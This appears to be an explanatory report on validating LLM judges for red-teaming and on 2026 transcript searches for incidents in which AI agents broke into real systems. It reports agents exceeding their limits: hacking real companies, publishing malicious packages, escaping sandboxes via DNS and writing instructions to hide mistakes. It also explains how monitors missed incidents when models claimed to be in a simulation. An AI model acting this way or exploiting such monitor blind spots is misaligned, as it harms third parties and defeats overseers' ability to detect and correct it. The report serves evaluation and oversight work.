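The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Many were right only about half the time, as if they were guessing, so they were little help in separating StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes. They may do better on ordinary outputs, because the test left out all the refusals that StrongREJECT had correctly passed.

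The method that made up to 10,000 attempts per request benefited most from the judge's false positives. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. It is less clear how much searches that refine their attempts step by step benefit from these errors. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as these searches went on, but the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. The searches may have accumulated errors more by making many attempts than by adapting to what misleads a judge.

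### Checking the finds outside the search

One remedy is to pass the finds to a second judge that the search has never used. Suppose the second judge confirms 90% of the 45 real successes and wrongly confirms 5% of the 199 false alarms. About 50 finds remain, and 80% of them are real. If it instead repeats the first judge's mistake on half of the false alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest, 145 finds remain and only 28% are real. The team also has to keep the second judge's scores out of later rounds of the search, or the search will start to collect that judge's mistakes too.

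Adding more judges of the same kind may not be enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of requests on which almost all of its judges agreed but were consistently wrong.

People should confirm the most serious finds before anyone reports them. Reading all 244 flagged attempts would take about 41 hours at ten minutes each. If that is too long, the team can read a random sample of 100. Finding 18 real successes in the sample would suggest that about 44 of the 244 are real, with a 95% interval from about 27 to 66.

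*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 18%, a single flagged output is probably a false alarm, but there is a 95% chance that at least one of 15 is a real failure. This calculation assumes independent errors, and a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request may well wrongly flag the next. Someone still has to read the flagged outputs to find any real failures.

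The team also needs newly labeled cases from every round, so that the labels cover the kinds of output the search is now producing. People can label a random sample of the round's flagged outputs and some of the unflagged ones. As before, the team should hold out part of this set for testing.

### How Petri and Bloom validate their judges

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that automates much of this process. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model needs. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

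Anthropic tested the judges mainly by comparing the scores that five models gave the same transcripts. o4-mini consistently gave lower scores for misalignment than the others, and GPT-5 seemed more lenient towards OpenAI's models. When one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. These checks measure consistency, but consistent judges can still be wrong. Anthropic considers the scores more informative for comparing models than as absolute rates, but leniency towards one company's models would distort those comparisons. Anthropic advises users to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts that people have read before running it on a larger scale.

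*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. To test possible judges, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them too. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of the transcripts correlated best with the human ranking (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). The researchers had refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

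The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four on average, too few to measure recall. A correlation also doesn't give the false positive rate at a score of 7, the threshold at which Bloom counts a behaviour as present. A judge can rank transcripts well and still score many harmless ones above the threshold.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on models with known faults. They instructed models to show ten quirks and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary version. Bloom separated the two for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This tests the whole process, from writing scenarios to judging the conversations, but instructed faults may be more obvious than natural ones, as with the sandbagging in MALT.

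Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the tool to 181 scenarios and used judges from three developers, but reported no new comparison with human labels. Anthropic later handed the project to Meridian Labs so that people outside the company would see the tool's results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* still lets users choose separate models as auditor and judge.

The design of the scenarios can also change the success rate. When Anthropic made the tests more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested, probably because they missed the opportunities, which were now less obvious. An accurate judge would then report a lower rate even if the models were no safer. Simulations may also differ from real use. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of Anthropic's replications of one security incident, and two newer models did so in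 roughly 30%, but Anthropic is cautious about these results for that reason.

### Expanding a few observed attacks

Once testers have found a successful attack, the developer will want to detect others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this could be done with one example of each attack strategy. They had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, aimed at different harmful goals. They then trained a classifier on these attacks and on ordinary user requests, and set its threshold to keep the system's refusal rate the same.

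With this classifier, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on attacks that used altered versions of them. Generating more variants helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect than the classifier did on the altered ones. Testing only on the original strategies would have made the rules look more effective than they were.

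The altered attacks were still versions of strategies the classifier had seen, so the results don't show how well it would detect an entirely new strategy. An LLM judge decided which attacks had succeeded, so its errors also affect both figures.

Someone with a few known failures could expand them in the same way to train a scanner. But all 1,000 variants of one failure belong to the same incident as the original, so they can't independently test a scanner designed using that failure.

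Later work treats this as a continuing process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that an existing detector caught 50%, 20% and 12% of attacks of three unfamiliar types, which is a strong reason to keep updating detectors. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a detector in live use that is updated after each confirmed new threat, and follows it through six rounds of updates.

*DARWIN* (2026) trains a detector on attacks that a program keeps generating. The paper reports that the detector's recall averaged 95.0% on nine sets of test cases. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, and a detector trained this way may be weak against attacks that the program never generates.

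### Forecasting rare failures from limited tests

A judge can only find failures that occur during the test. If a team makes 900 attempts and none succeeds, it can rule out a success rate above about 0.33% at 95% confidence, but a lower rate could still produce failures in use, where users may send millions of requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model misbehaves when it receives that request. A request that fails on the first attempt might elicit the misbehavior once in 1,000 repeats. Even if each of a million requests has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

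The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the scores of rarer requests, and convert them back to probabilities.

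The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Suppose that 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. A line through these two points gives:

| Share of requests | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
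| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests gave forecasts that were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time.

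They also used the forecasts to decide whether a cheap or a more expensive model should write the attacks on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the model's defences would break this assumption. The forecast also depends on only ten requests, so another test sample could produce quite a different forecast.

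Judge errors can ruin such a forecast. The researchers avoided most of them by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model. Suppose a team instead samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests and scores them with a judge that has a false positive rate of 2%. Even if the model never misbehaves, the ten highest-scoring requests will have about 6 to 8 false alarms each, so their elicitation probabilities will appear to be 6% to 8%. The team would then be extrapolating from the judge's mistakes, so people need to check the flagged answers to those ten requests before the team fits the line.

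## Anthropic's search for security incidents in its stored transcripts

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts several times for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The largest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found all four incidents the company already knew about. The first search had missed one of the four, but not because the scanner was inaccurate.

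### The July review

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A sample can easily miss an incident that happened only once.

The full review of 141,006 runs began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic had identified three incidents by the next day. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August:

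| Model | Runs | What the model did | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and extracted credentials and user data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real | July |
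| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Tried to abort the exercise, failed, and later took control of an outsider's machine | August |

The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months.

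### Transcripts missing from the first search

In July, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses where to look, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, then scanned the missed set and found the January incident.

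This was a failure of coverage, and the set that staff assembled for METR happened to serve as the independent record that exposed it.

The July search could have missed incidents because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents came from exercises that the company had until then thought were offline, so its beliefs about which runs had internet access were unreliable.

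### A scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then made the search about 3,400 times larger. The larger search covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a model starts for part of a task. The first stage looked for signs of internet access in the transcripts themselves, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, so nobody had to decide in advance which runs could have reached the internet. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

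The first stage still relies on internet access leaving a recognisable trace. The known incidents left plenty of traces, because each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and reached the internet on about the thirtieth. A run that made one brief outside request might be much harder to find.

Even a search of everything a developer has stored can also miss what its models did on other organisations' systems. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a July evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The AI Incident Database attributes 17 events in AISI's tests to the model and records that AISI detected and contained the activity. Anthropic left this case out of its September assessment.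 The transcripts were probably not among the 481 million, because AISI had run the evaluation.

The corpus may also have contained less severe cases. In a separate scan of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no model that had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic gave no count of these cases.

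### How much the recovery proves

If the scan catches each incident independently, recovering four out of four puts the exact lower limit on its recall at 47%, with one-sided 95% confidence. The limit depends on how many independent cases there really are:

| What counts as one case | Cases | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 7 | 65% |
| Each incident | 4 | 47% |
| Each incident, but counting two that used the same route to the internet as one | 3 | 37% |
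| All exercises from the same outside company | 1 | 5% |

A count of seven incidents is too high because the four Opus 4.7 runs were a single incident. That leaves four, which may also be too high, because the same company, Irregular, had built all the exercises, and the early version of Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route as the internal research model.

Anthropic also reports that the scan recovered all four incidents, but it may have missed some of the seven runs. One incident involved four Opus 4.7 runs, and the scan needed to catch only one of them to recover it. If the scan catches each run independently, the lower limit on its recall for single runs is 39%.

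All of these limits depend on the known incidents being typical of the undiscovered ones. But Anthropic knew about these four only because earlier searches of its transcripts had found them, so a new scan for signs of internet access was likely to find them again, even if it missed others.

Anthropic does not appear to have reported that it tested versions of the scan on the known incidents to choose between them, read a sample of the unflagged transcripts, or measured how many harmless transcripts Claude wrongly flagged. The result is therefore better described as a recovery check than as calibration. It is also unclear whether staff wrote Claude's instructions with the four incidents in mind. If they did, the incidents were design cases, and even the 47% limit doesn't apply.

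The number of false alarms matters because only about 1 in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed belonged to a known incident. If Claude had wrongly escalated 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to read 9,200 of them, which would take one person about nine months at ten minutes each. Anthropic published its results within weeks of finding the January incident, so Claude must have escalated far fewer transcripts than that, or a large team read them, or some received only a quick look. A very strict second stage or hurried readers could have missed real incidents. In its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives.

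Even if a random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts had contained no incidents, the rest could still have contained as many as about 470,000, so planting known failures would have been more practical. Anthropic's simulated replications produced about 120 runs in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions. Once people had confirmed the labels, Anthropic could have used those transcripts to measure how often Claude recognised such behaviour in the second stage.

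The recovery check was still useful because missing any of the four incidents would have revealed a problem with the software, the first-stage rules or Claude's instructions. But all four came from one company's exercises, so finding them again can't show whether the scan worked on other kinds of transcript, such as those from training environments.

### Existing monitors and the first three incidents

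Anthropic also tested whether its other monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The main test used an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact and looks mostly for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. A Claude Opus 4.8 judge does the first reading, and a second filter checks its flags. Anthropic tried the monitor with and without the model's written reasoning:

| Incident | With the model's reasoning | Without it |
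|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident | Flagged nothing |

Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as permitted. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of the model's tools, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

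Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't work in every case. The monitor detected the harm the internal research model was causing because the model's reasoning eventually identified it. The rest of the transcript gave little sign that the model had harmed anyone. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and flag a transcript if either version does, but this would add false alarms. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a false positive rate for either version, so it isn't clear whether the combination would outperform a single monitor at the same flag rate.

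The verdict on Mythos 5 also depends on how the system combines flags. Flagging one per cent of the run's actions produces about 19 flags, which would raise the alarm if the system required only one. Whether that rule would work depends on how many flags a harmless run of the same length produces.

Two other systems show why catching known failures isn't enough. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block requests for help with hacking, would have stopped all three incidents. The instructions alone triggered them, before Claude had done anything, because the instructions openly called for hacking, so the classifiers would presumably have stopped harmless runs of the same exercises too. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before a coding agent carries it out, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research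 model's. Anthropic uses neither system in its security evaluations because they flag too much.

Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for sandbox escapes reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It built those monitors in response to the incidents, so this is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of escape.

The offline monitor caught two of the three incidents, which gives a lower limit of 14% on its recall and is almost useless as an estimate. But the one miss, together with a second test on the same transcript without the reasoning, showed that the monitor can treat a model's mistaken account of its own situation as true. A few known failures can expose a weakness like this even when they are too few to show how often it causes a miss.

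METR ran into the same problem when it used AI models to analyse the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. AISI also concluded from Mythos 5's attack on GitHub that mistaken reasoning can make dangerous actions look harmless to a monitor, as TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports. People can also be swayed by a model's reasoning. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures, partly because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

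### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. With that access, METR could also test the search itself, for example by drawing its own sample of unflagged transcripts or checking the list of scanned transcripts against Anthropic's records of what it ran.

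METR did not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. It had published two other assessments of Anthropic, but neither can replace those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report Anthropic wrote. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the later report covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the investigation into the hacking incidents.

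METR had much narrower access when it investigated OpenAI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for about two months, so the investigation did not cover most of that period. The Decoder reports that METR says a proper investigation should establish the scope of the misbehaviour, including which models took part and which safeguards were active.

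### Reviews by other developers

OpenAI's reviews have uncovered incidents gradually. In late July, the company said its review had so far found no other activity on the level of the Hugging Face attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 11 August the company discovered that an agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. The July statement was not necessarily wrong, because OpenAI may consider the portal case less serious, but the review was unfinished when the company made it. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways, and it expects the review to take several months.

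Some of the failures came after problems had been detected, so a better scanner would not have fixed them. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Office of Rep. Casar says that evaluations also continued after another alert on 5 July. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI also failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

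In another case, the rules for interpreting alerts were at fault. On 20 September, an agent in training used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get around the network restrictions and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found more. Mediafax reports that the monitor had underrated the severity of some of them. If an agent did not get the information it was looking for, that failure sometimes counted as evidence that the agent had not got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. A written definition should therefore specify whether an unsuccessful attempt counts. DNS requests may also leave different traces from ordinary web traffic, so they would be a useful test for a first stage like Anthropic's.

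After finding one failure, OpenAI also measured how common it was. On 9 July, a monitor detected that GPT-5.6 Sol was including instructions to hide mistakes in the summaries it wrote for later stages of a task. The behaviour appeared in 2.15% of that model's summaries and 0.27% of GPT-6 Astra's, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*. Even this eightfold difference is hard to interpret without the monitor's error rates.

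Like Anthropic, OpenAI tested an existing safeguard on a known incident. According to CyberScoop, it ran its auto-review system on some of the runs from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The test covered only this one incident.

Google and Meta do not appear to have published a comparable search, although Meta has reported smaller incidents with its own agents. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all contributed models and non-public information to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Failures from several developers could test a scanner on more varied cases than four incidents from one company's exercises.

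Evidence from outside a developer's transcripts can also reveal what its searches missed. According to TRT Haber, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had scanned Hugging Face's network for weaknesses as early as 13 May. The Office of Rep. Casar dates the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet restrictions to 26 May. Both dates can be right if the agents scanning on 13 May had permission to use the internet. Otherwise, the breaches began earlier than OpenAI's reports indicate.
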